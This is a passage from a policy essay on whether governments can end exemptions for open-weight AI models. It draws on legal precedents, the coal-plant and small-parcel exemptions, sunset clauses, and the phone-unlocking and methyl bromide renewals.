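Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about attackers, who are rarely legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

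Amodei also rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects the reverse, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions before release. He concedes that the tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks this is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

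Amodei's critics see regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest companies use regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source's claim conflicts with Amodei's account, although the source did not say which laboratories were involved.

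Amodei's proposal would help his company less than a ban would, because Anthropic's own models would have to take the tests. It could still favour closed models without mentioning them. If Heron and a closed model had the same dangerous abilities, the closed model might pass because its developer can monitor users and block requests, while Heron might fail because anyone can remove its safeguards. That outcome would be reasonable if the difference in risk is real, but the closed laboratories would still profit from it.

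The closed laboratories do not always want the same rules either. When Massachusetts considered a law on frontier AI, Anthropic backed a version that required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

Every prominent participant in this dispute has money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right. Whether open models help attackers more than defenders is a factual question, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology. Motives are more useful for predicting what a government will do. Opponents of a proposal to end the exemption can now point to its supporters' financial interests as a reason to distrust them, which makes it easier for officials to put off a decision.

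### Coal plants and small parcels

Some older exemptions lasted for decades after lawmakers expected them to fade away, and others with millions of users ended within months.

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet national emission standards. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners modified them in a way that increased pollution, though states could impose their own limits. Lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out and close. But the exemption made those plants more valuable because their owners, unlike new competitors, did not have to pay for pollution controls, so they kept the plants running.

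In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that power units dating from 1978 or earlier had produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide, more than three times as much per unit of electricity as newer plants. Owners and regulators also fought for years over what counted as a modification. Utilities described large renovations as routine maintenance, and in 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to let them replace equipment worth up to 20% of a unit's value without triggering the new standards. A federal court struck this down in 2006. The European Commission's one-third test for modified AI models may cause similar arguments, since the owner of an old model also benefits from keeping changes below the threshold.

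The old plants eventually lost much of their advantage, though Congress never abolished the exemption outright. In 1990, twenty years after exempting them, it put a national cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants. The cap covered the dirtiest plants from 1995 and most others from 2000, whatever their age. Existing plants received most of their emission permits free and could sell those they did not need, so Congress in effect paid the owners to accept the change.

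The US exemption from customs duty for small parcels ended differently. After 2016, a person in the US could import goods worth up to $800 a day without paying duty. The number of parcels entering this way grew from about 140 million in 2014 to more than 1.3 billion in 2024, many of them from the Chinese shopping sites Shein and Temu. President Trump first ended the exemption for Chinese goods in February 2025, then restored it within days because customs officers could not process the parcels. He ended it again for China in May and for the rest of the world on August 29. Congress also voted to repeal the law that allowed the exemption, effective July 2027.

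Olson's theory explains why the small-parcel exemption ended even though it had far more users than the old power plants had owners. Each shopper lost only a little on each order, while the opponents were concentrated and included American textile makers and shops that competed with Shein and Temu. The exemption's biggest winners were foreign companies, and ending it raised revenue for the government. Most importantly, ending it destroyed nothing that an American voter or company had built, because every parcel is a new transaction that passes through customs and the government left alone the parcels it had already let in. The owner of an old power plant, by contrast, had a large local investment, workers, and customers who would see the cost of new equipment on their bills.

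Chinese open models resemble Temu's parcels in that their developers are foreign and have few allies in Washington. The campaign of July 2026 turned out differently because American companies, unlike Temu's shoppers, had built products on what they received. Withdrawing the exemption only for future releases would leave those products working, so it should meet less resistance than an order to stop using existing models. The companies would still object, because they expect to get the next model too.

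The coal plants show a drawback of withdrawing the exemption only for future models. If developers had to pass expensive tests before publishing a new model but anyone could go on adapting Heron freely, Heron would gain the kind of advantage the old power plants had. Fewer new models would replace it, and more people would work on improving it. The effect should be smaller than with power plants, because software companies drop an outdated model much sooner than a utility closes a plant, and because foreign developers would continue to publish new models. It would be largest if the testing rule worked well and most countries adopted it.

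## Legal limits on taking an exemption back

When a government ends an exemption, companies that opposed the decision can challenge it in court. They can argue that officials ignored how much people relied on the old rule, punished conduct that was legal at the time, took private property or restricted speech. The first three arguments do little for a company that wants to publish its next model under the old rule, but they are stronger against measures that affect existing copies. The speech argument is strongest against a rule that makes developers ask permission before they publish.

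### Reliance on the old rule

US federal agencies may reverse their own policies, but under the Administrative Procedure Act a court can cancel a decision the agency has not properly explained. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), after the broadcasting regulator began to treat even a single swear word on television as indecent. The regulator had to show that it knew it was changing course and give good reasons, but it did not have to prove that the new policy was better than the old one. An agency must give a fuller explanation when people have seriously relied on the old policy.

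*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) applied this test to an exemption. American car dealers do not have to pay overtime to people who sell or repair cars, and from 1978 the Labor Department accepted that this exemption also covered service advisers, who sell repairs to customers. In 2011 the department reversed its position. The Court refused to defer to the new rule because the department had given almost no explanation for the change, even though dealers had based their pay arrangements on the old position for decades.

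Calling an exemption provisional does not remove this protection entirely. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the government had ended a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children stay and work for two years at a time. The memo that created the programme stated that it conferred no rights, so the government argued that nobody could rely on it. The Court agreed that the disclaimer was relevant but ruled, by five votes to four, that the department should have considered people's reliance before ending the programme.

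Expectations about enforcement count for less. In a 2025 case about flavoured e-cigarettes, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that agencies must consider serious reliance interests, but it sided with the Food and Drug Administration. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion does not qualify as a serious reliance interest.

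An agency that ends an exemption only for future models can answer the reliance argument in a few pages, because companies that built products on Heron can keep using it. The agency would have to explain much more if it ordered websites to delete Heron or customers to stop using it. If its explanation fell short, a court would normally send the decision back, and the agency could reissue it with better reasons.

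The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress or the president, and the export control statute exempts BIS from most of it, including the provisions on judicial review. BIS, the agency most likely to act on model weights, is therefore the least exposed to a reliance argument.

### Punishing what was legal at the time

In 1984, the US health department reissued a rule on hospital costs, applied it to bills from 1981, and told seven hospitals to return more than $2 million. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has clearly given it that power.

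Congress can apply a civil law to past events, but courts assume it did not mean to unless it said so clearly. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a colleague had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf before Congress gave victims the right to claim damages, and the Court refused to apply the new right to her case. The test is whether a law attaches new legal consequences to events that are already over. A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets people's plans. The Constitution also forbids Congress to impose criminal punishment for an act that was legal when the person did it.

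Heron's developer finished publishing the model in January, so the government cannot fine the company in September for skipping a test that no rule required when it published. Hosting, using and possessing a model are ongoing acts, so a law can prohibit them from a given date. Anyone who deletes the file by then does not break the law.

The developer's duties are harder to classify. An order to report new incidents concerns the future, but making the company pay for damage done by copies downloaded in January comes much closer to punishing the publication, even if the damage happens later. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let Congress make a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care, although the justices in the majority disagreed about which part of the Constitution this violated. Liability for past releases is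 probably the riskiest duty to impose on the developer afterwards.

### Taking property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court considered whether a ban on selling property counts as taking it. Federal regulations let dealers in Native American artefacts keep pieces containing feathers older than the laws protecting the birds, but not sell them. The Court found no taking, although the ban prevented the most profitable use of the property. The Court called the dealers' remaining rights to possess, transport and give away the pieces "crucial".

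The Court also explained that Congress could ban the sale of old feathers along with new ones because there was no sure way to tell a feather's age, so sellers could easily have passed off new feathers as old. A government could make a similar argument for a ban covering every version of Heron, since website operators often cannot tell whether a modified model dates from before the rule.

*Allard* clearly supports a ban on cloud companies selling access to Heron. It gives less support to a ban on download sites, because they give Heron away, and the right to give property away was one of those the Court considered crucial. A ban on free distribution would not necessarily be a taking, since everyone who has a copy could still run it, but a government that relied on *Allard* to defend the ban would be extending the decision.

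A ban on possession goes further. Maryland banned devices that make guns fire faster, including those people already owned, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not a taking because the state had not seized the devices for itself or given them to anyone else. Another court might disagree, but most downloaders would receive little compensation, because they paid nothing for Heron and could probably replace it with a similar free model. A company that had spent months adapting Heron could claim more.

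### Legitimate expectations in Europe

EU law protects similar interests through the principles of legal certainty and legitimate expectations. Legal certainty requires that people can know which rules apply to them. *Good things to remember about the EU principles* (2020), a guide to the case law by the tax website VATupdate, quotes the main condition for protecting legitimate expectations, that an authority must have given "precise assurances". It is not enough that a rule has existed for a long time.

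A government may be able to end an exemption before its announced end date. Germany had exempted biofuels from fuel tax until the end of 2009, but in 2007 it replaced the exemption for blended fuels with a quota requiring fuel companies to sell a minimum share of biofuel. Plantanol, which sold a mixture of diesel and vegetable oil, sued. In *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009), the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU legal principles did not, as a rule, stop a country from ending a tax exemption early. It left the German court to decide whether a careful business could have foreseen the change. The German law had provided for regular reports and adjustments from the start, which weakened Plantanol's case.

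Courts have since accepted very short notice. On July 8, 2015, the British government announced that it would end an exemption for renewable electricity from a tax on energy use, and it did so on August 1. Infinis, a large renewable energy company that had planned its business around the exemption, challenged the decision and lost in the Court of Appeal, according to Tax Journal's *Withdrawal of exemption without notice*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the judges found the government had never promised to keep the exemption or to give notice.

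A €300 million investment by the oil company Total did not stop France from ending a tax exemption for palm oil fuels either. Total had spent the money converting a refinery to make biofuels, in agreement with the government. *French court's palm oil ruling a victory against 'fake green fuels'*, by Transport & Environment, a campaign group that welcomed the decision, reports that the French constitutional court found the change justified by the growth of palm oil production and the land it used.

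If courts treated open models the same way, a government could end an exemption because new evidence showed that the models were more dangerous than previously thought, even if companies had spent heavily on them. A transition period would make the change easier to defend in court, particularly if companies had to stop using a model they already had.

### The price of a broken promise

In 2007, Spain issued a decree that offered renewable energy plants fixed prices and stated that later revisions would not affect plants already operating. Investors built many more solar plants than the government had planned for. Between 2010 and 2014, the government cut the payments, including those to existing plants.

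Foreign investors took Spain to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. By December 2022 Spain faced 51 claims worth €8 billion in total (Keeley, 2022). Investors lost some of these cases and received less than they asked for in others. In May 2026 *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (Euro Weekly News, 2026) put the unpaid awards at more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs. Six months earlier, *US court orders Spain to pay an additional 44 million euros* (Noriega, 2025) had put them at €2.179 billion.

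Investors have also struggled to collect their awards from Spain. The European Commission regards some payments as illegal state aid and has ordered Spain not to pay one of the awards. Courts outside the EU generally side with investors. Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025), a legal guide, notes that an Australian court ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million for four awards. In July 2026 a US judge entered another judgment against Spain, for more than $28.1 million, according to Mealey's *Judge Awards $28.1M Against Spain In ICSID Energy Award Case* (2026). Spain has made at least one payment, to the investment company Blasket.

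Investors who sued in Spanish courts over the same cuts lost in virtually every case, as the Spanish lawyers Silván and Manzanedo write in the Chambers guide. The Energy Charter Treaty protected the foreign investors. AI developers cannot use it, though a foreign company that had built data centres to run open models might be able to invoke another investment treaty. The company would still need something like the Spanish decree, and no government has promised open developers a fixed benefit for a fixed time.

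A government that promises an exemption by contract could owe damages if it later withdraws it. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, though the new law stayed in force. The Manhattan Institute has proposed protecting laboratories from antitrust law in return for scheduled open releases. That arrangement could lead to similar claims if the government signed contracts and later stopped the releases.

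### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and American courts have considered since the 1990s whether that protection covers software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, which then required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code, the version that people write and read, was expression because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

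In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court extended protection to source code in general. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The government could still regulate what the code did if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny, a moderately strict test. A third court applied that test in 2001 and upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

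In February 2026 the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, rejected the idea that all code is speech. The judges found the comparison with music misleading, because a score has no purely functional use. Someone who claims protection must now show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) counts five factors in the test:

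- the technical nature of the code, such as whether people or only machines can read it
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- the purpose of the code
- what, if anything, it communicates

The losing side has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and in September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

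Most of these factors count against weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, add that nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and read the Bernstein opinion as denying object code protection, but the judges in that case expressed no opinion on it.

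Defenders of open models have two good replies. First, Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. Second, some researchers publish weights to communicate. A scientist who claims to have found how a small model stores facts may release the weights so that others can check the claim. Under the Third Circuit's test, this scientist would have a much better case than a company that releases Heron as a product.

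Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. This is a strong argument against a law that dictates what a chatbot says about politics. It is less useful against a test for hacking ability, because the government would be objecting to what the model can do to a network.

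Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict them for a sufficient reason. Mark and Scher expect a rule aimed at a model's functions to face intermediate scrutiny and probably survive. A rule based on the content of the model's answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, might have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. They think the government could still win, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

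Requiring developers to write documents raises a different speech problem, because it forces them to say something. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. But according to Lawfare, he warned that the company might eventually win, and xAI has appealed.

### Licensing before publication

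Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone hears it. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It lost because it could not meet the very high standard of proof, which one justice described as "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

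A licensing scheme for models would face a less strict test than an outright ban. According to Mark and Scher, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the NTIA that the government might need to tailor its measures on open models to the First Amendment.

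Vagle's approach makes sense for a regulator that doesn't want to wait for the Supreme Court. If weights turn out not to be speech, the safeguards will have taken some time and effort. If the regulator leaves them out and weights turn out to be speech, a court may strike down the whole scheme, and developers could publish freely until Congress or the regulator replaced it.

The safeguards have a drawback when the evidence is uncertain. If the government must justify each refusal by a deadline, a model will be published whenever the tests are inconclusive, as tests lasting only a few days often will be. A longer deadline would help, but each extension makes the scheme look more like a ban. Opponents of licensing would answer that a regulator able to refuse a model on suspicion could also refuse one for political reasons.

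### Republishing a model that is already public

After Heron's release, the government would have to act against people who repost it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast a phone call between union negotiators that an unknown person had illegally recorded. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish the host, who had taken no part in the recording, for sharing information of public concern.

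Someone who reposts Heron has one advantage over the radio host, because the developer gave the file away legally. But the Third Circuit reads *Bartnicki* narrowly. The host shared a recording of speech on a public issue so that people could hear it, while people mostly repost weights so that others can run them. The ruling on the DVD program also favours the government, since the court upheld an order that barred a website from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere.

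The government's case would weaken as Heron spread. Intermediate scrutiny requires a restriction to have a real benefit, and a judge may ask what deleting Heron from American websites achieves if foreign ones still offer it. The government could reply, as MacCarthy argues, that deletion keeps the model away from casual users, though this would be more convincing in the first week than after a year.

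### How strong the two exemptions are

The American exemption gives developers very little to rely on. As Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in October, so a company cannot easily claim that it planned its business around the text. The review is also voluntary, so adding open models to it would impose no duty that a court could cancel.

The companies that officials briefed could point to the reported statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. That statement resembles Spain's promise to existing plants, but Spain published its promise in a decree, and a treaty let investors enforce it. Developers would have a much better First Amendment case if Congress made the review mandatory, particularly if the threshold stayed classified, because they could not know whether they met it.

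Developers have more to rely on in Europe because Article 53(2) is part of a regulation, which they can invoke in any EU court. But it sets no end date, and it excludes models with systemic risk. If the Commission designates Heron in September, the company can hardly claim to be surprised. Lawmakers could also delete the exemption, and a transition period like the two years they gave older models would answer most objections.

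The Commission would have more trouble ending the exemption for some developers by reinterpreting "free and open-source". In the 2005 competition case *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines and cannot depart from them in an individual case without a good reason. The Commission could adopt a stricter reading for the future, but it would struggle to fine a developer for the months when the developer's licence met the earlier published reading.

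## Sunset clauses and exemptions that must be renewed

A company has a weak reliance claim if the law that exempted it included a sunset clause, which sets the date the exemption ends. The exemption ends on that date unless lawmakers vote to renew it, so blocking a repeal is not enough for its supporters to keep it.

### How inaction ends an exemption

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, because 41 senators can keep a debate open and prevent a vote. If 50 senators want to keep an exemption for open models and 50 want to end it, a permanent exemption survives because its opponents are ten votes short of repealing it. An exemption with a sunset clause expires, because its supporters would also need 60 votes to renew it.

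*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) explains that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens when nobody acts. This difference matters a great deal because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. When the First Congress debated an import tax, Elbridge Gerry warned that the president or a single house could block its repeal if it had no end date, and Congress included one.

Unlike a sunset clause, a review clause makes officials reconsider a rule by a certain date but leaves it in force if they do nothing. Since 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had to review its rules for telecoms companies in every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made any of those rules unnecessary. Another law requires it to review its limits on owning broadcasters, now every four years. The FCC did not finish the review due in 2018 until December 2023, after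 a court had set a deadline, and the limits stayed in force during the delay.

Sunset laws usually include a review as well as an expiry date. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) describes two parts: a threat of termination that forces lawmakers to act, and a framework for evaluating how the programme has worked. Without the threat, lawmakers can easily ignore the evaluation.

A sunset clause can, however, protect a provision until it expires. Gersen points out that opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year of a law that will expire in the third. If a dangerous open model appeared early in a three-year exemption, some officials would probably prefer to wait for the end date. With a ten-year term, people at first treat the law as permanent, and the exemption has time to gain the kind of supporters who kept old power plants running.

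Whether an exemption expires by default also matters less when one office controls the rule. The White House can rewrite its framework at any time, but the European Parliament and the Council would have to agree on a law to delete the EU's exemption for open models.

### Tax breaks that Congress kept

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 resembles an exemption for open models because it spared a young industry from some taxes for a limited time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) explains that the law stopped state and local governments from taxing internet access for three years and banned taxes that discriminated against online commerce.

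Congress extended the ban on taxing Internet access eight times by the end of 2015, according to Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016). The ban lapsed for about a year from November 2003, and Congress then restored it retroactively. On February 11, 2016, the Senate voted 75 to 20 to make it permanent, in a bill mainly about enforcing customs duties (Cowan, 2016, *Congress approves permanent Internet access tax ban*). President Obama signed the bill on February 24.

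The industry was no longer young by then, but the ban had become harder to end. The share of American households with internet access at home had grown from about a quarter in 1998 to about three quarters in 2015, so a senator who let the ban expire would have risked a new charge on most voters' monthly bills.

The same bill set an end date for the exemption that had let some states keep taxing internet access because they already did so in 1998. Sales Tax Institute's *Congress Approves Permanent Extension of Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists seven that still taxed it in 2016, including Texas and Ohio. These seven had far less support in Congress than the ban did, and the article reports that they had to stop by June 30, 2020.

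Lawmakers sometimes set an end date because a procedural rule requires it, not because they plan to reconsider the law. Congress passed President George W. Bush's 2001 and 2003 tax cuts through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law*, a Senate rule prohibits laws passed this way from increasing the deficit after the period that the budget covers. The cuts therefore had to expire, whatever their supporters intended.

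Congress renewed the Bush tax cuts for two years at the end of 2010, and they expired on December 31, 2012. Two days later a new law restored most of them retroactively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of the Tax Provisions in the American Taxpayer Relief Act*, so most people's income tax did not change. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimated in *Budget Deal Makes Permanent 82 Percent of President Bush's Tax Cuts* that the law made 82% of the cuts permanent. Making all of them permanent would have cost $3.4 trillion over ten years.

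Few politicians would have let all the temporary tax provisions expire. Americans would have paid over $500 billion more in 2013, or nearly $3,500 for the average household, and about nine in ten would have faced a higher bill (Tax Policy Center's *What did the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 do*). The deadline still gave opponents of the tax cuts some bargaining power, since the highest earners lost part of their cuts.

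Congress did let one tax cut lapse that helped nearly every worker. It had reduced employees' share of the Social Security payroll tax from 6.2% to 4.2% for 2011 and 2012. It had presented this cut as short-term help for a weak economy, and people had received it for only two years, while some of the income tax cuts were more than ten years old. The number of people who benefit is therefore a poor guide on its own to whether a tax cut will be renewed, because they also need time to start treating the benefit as normal.

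### Surveillance powers that lapsed

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set the most disputed ones to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made most of these permanent but kept expiration dates on two. One allowed wiretaps that follow a target who changes phones, and the other let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage case. A third temporary power, from a 2004 law, allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism even if nothing linked them to a foreign group.

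Congress moved the end date five times, to December 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011 and June 2015 (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). By then, leaks had revealed that the National Security Agency was using the second power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The three powers lapsed on June 1, 2015. Congress revived them a day later with new limits, which supporters of the powers accepted because they needed the votes.

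The powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020, and Congress has not renewed them. Majorities in both the House and the Senate voted for a renewal that spring, but the two houses passed different versions and never agreed on one text.

After expiry, the government may still use the old powers in investigations that began before the end date, or for offences committed before it. In a letter to Congress, the Justice Department said it had relied on this exception in a limited number of cases.

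A much larger surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapsed on June 12, 2026. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Its renewal ran into trouble after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies and Democrats opposed an extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

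The lapse has had little immediate effect because orders already in force continue until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that a court approved a year of collection on March 17, so the programme can run until March 2027. In early December Congress was still debating whether to restore the law and whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

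A dispute over an appointment thus helped end one of the government's main intelligence powers. If an exemption for open models had an end date, it could also lapse or survive for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

### How often temporary laws expire

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws studied in the Israeli parliament had expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Famous temporary laws give a different picture because they are often famous for being repeatedly renewed by Congress.

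Many temporary laws deal with a temporary problem, and nobody fights for them once it has gone, so their expiry does not mean that an exemption with organised supporters would probably expire too. The American ban on assault weapons is a better example, because it was disputed and ended on schedule despite proposals to make it permanent.

After Colorado passed a general sunset law in 1976, about half of American states adopted laws that would close agencies unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. The reviews took a lot of work, and the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations. Several states later repealed or replaced their laws, and the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* calls the research on the laws' effectiveness mixed.

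End dates also affect which laws pass. This is hard to measure because sponsors may add a sunset clause to a bill that is already in trouble. To address this problem, Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, treated the number of children each legislator had as a source of random variation in the choice to include a sunset clause. They estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by 60% on average, and by about 20% for the bills that had one. The estimates assume that legislators' families affect a bill's chances only through the choice to include a sunset clause, which is hard to check.

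*The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, also about Israel, supports the general finding. Government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills as a whole, and the government sometimes used an end date to overcome objections or avoid scrutiny.

Sunset clauses have a serious drawback for open models. Some lawmakers who would refuse a permanent exemption may accept a three-year one because they think they can correct a mistake later. But models published under the exemption remain public after it expires. The end date may therefore lead to the release of models that would have been held back if lawmakers had debated a permanent exemption.

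### Unlocking phones

Some exemptions must be renewed regularly, with fresh evidence each time. US copyright law bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for some otherwise legal purposes. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions after the Copyright Office has collected evidence. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is preventing lawful uses or is likely to do so in the next three years.

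Phone companies used such locks to tie handsets to their own networks. The Librarian first allowed customers to unlock their phones in 2006, and again in 2010. In 2012 the evidence indicated that companies had become more willing to unlock phones when contracts ended, and that shops sold plenty of unlocked ones. The Librarian therefore ended the exemption for phones bought after January 26, 2013, but kept it for those bought by then, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2014).

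The unlocking exemption ended because its supporters had not shown that people still needed it. Nobody had to prove that unlocking did any harm. The consumer group that had petitioned for renewal wrote in Consumer Reports' *Comments to the U.S. Copyright Office* that both the decision and the reason surprised it.

Supporters of the exemption then petitioned the White House, gathering more than 114,000 signatures, according to the copyright lawyer Jonathan Band. Congress restored the 2010 exemption from August 1, 2014, and also let owners have someone else unlock their phones. The requirement to prove a need had ended the exemption for about 18 months, until pressure from phone owners led Congress to reverse the result.

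Congress did not make the exemption permanent, apparently in part because of trade agreements the US had signed. It came up for renewal again in 2015 and has been renewed in every round since. Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has let supporters renew an existing exemption with a short statement if nobody brings strong new evidence against it. This saves everyone work, but it makes the process somewhat more like a review clause, because people who want to end an exemption now have to do more.

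### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests. Farmers used it to treat soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and millers used it to fumigate their buildings. It also damages the ozone layer, so industrial countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, to stop producing and using it by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members accepted as critical.

To get a critical use exemption, an American grower first applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If the government supported the request, it nominated the use to the other treaty members, and an expert committee assessed it. The members then decided how much to allow, and EPA issued a rule permitting production. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a round could take up to three years. If any of these bodies refused or did nothing, the grower got no new gas.

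Applicants had to show that they had no workable alternative, and their governments had to show that research into alternatives was under way. The categories were very narrow. *Critical use exemptions* (2005), a decision published by the UN Environment Programme, lists 180 kilograms for chicory and 35 kilograms for electronic equipment among Belgium's exemptions for 2006.

The first results were poor. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2004) reported that industrial countries argued they had no affordable substitute, and that the members allowed more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 and later added to it. The US received 37% of its 1991 level. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network complained in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that American use would go up in the year the ban began.

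The amounts then fell almost to zero. The table compares the production and consumption that the members permitted for 2006, from UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004), with those for 2021, from UNEP's *Decision XXXI/4* and UNEP's decision of the following year.

| | 2006 (tonnes) | 2021 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,898 | 0 |
| European Union | 3,225 | 0 |
| Israel | 880 | 0 |
| Japan | 581 | 0 |
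| Australia | 66 | 29 |
| Canada | 45 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 41 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 7 | 0 |
| South Africa | Not yet subject to the ban | 24 |
| Argentina | Not yet subject to the ban | 11 |
| Total | 11,743 | 70 |

The total fell by more than 99%, even though the ban had by then extended to developing countries. The 2006 column also excludes about 3,000 tonnes that the members had approved provisionally. The American allowance fell steadily, to about 2% of the 1991 level by 2013, and the US last received one for 2016. By 2021 Australia and Canada were using their allowances only for strawberry runners, the young plants that growers sell to fruit farms.

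Better alternatives explain part of the decline. The renewal requirement probably explains another part, because growers had to look for alternatives to keep their exemption. The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to treat goods for quarantine or before shipping, but that exemption never has to be renewed. That use stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year while critical uses disappeared. This suggests that the renewal requirement mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because many importing countries require the treatment and there is no good substitute for it against some pests.

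The growers also had less political support than phone owners. Few voters noticed what farmers put in the soil, and even if an American lobby persuaded Congress, other countries still had to agree. The growers faced a heavier burden of proof because the committee could compare one country's request for tomatoes with how tomato growers elsewhere had managed without the chemical.

### Permission that nobody needs again

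In all these cases, expiry worked because people needed legal permission again. An internet provider sends another bill next month, an investigator asks for another wiretap, and a strawberry grower fumigates again next season. But someone who downloaded Heron in January can keep running it after the exemption expires, because they already have everything they need.

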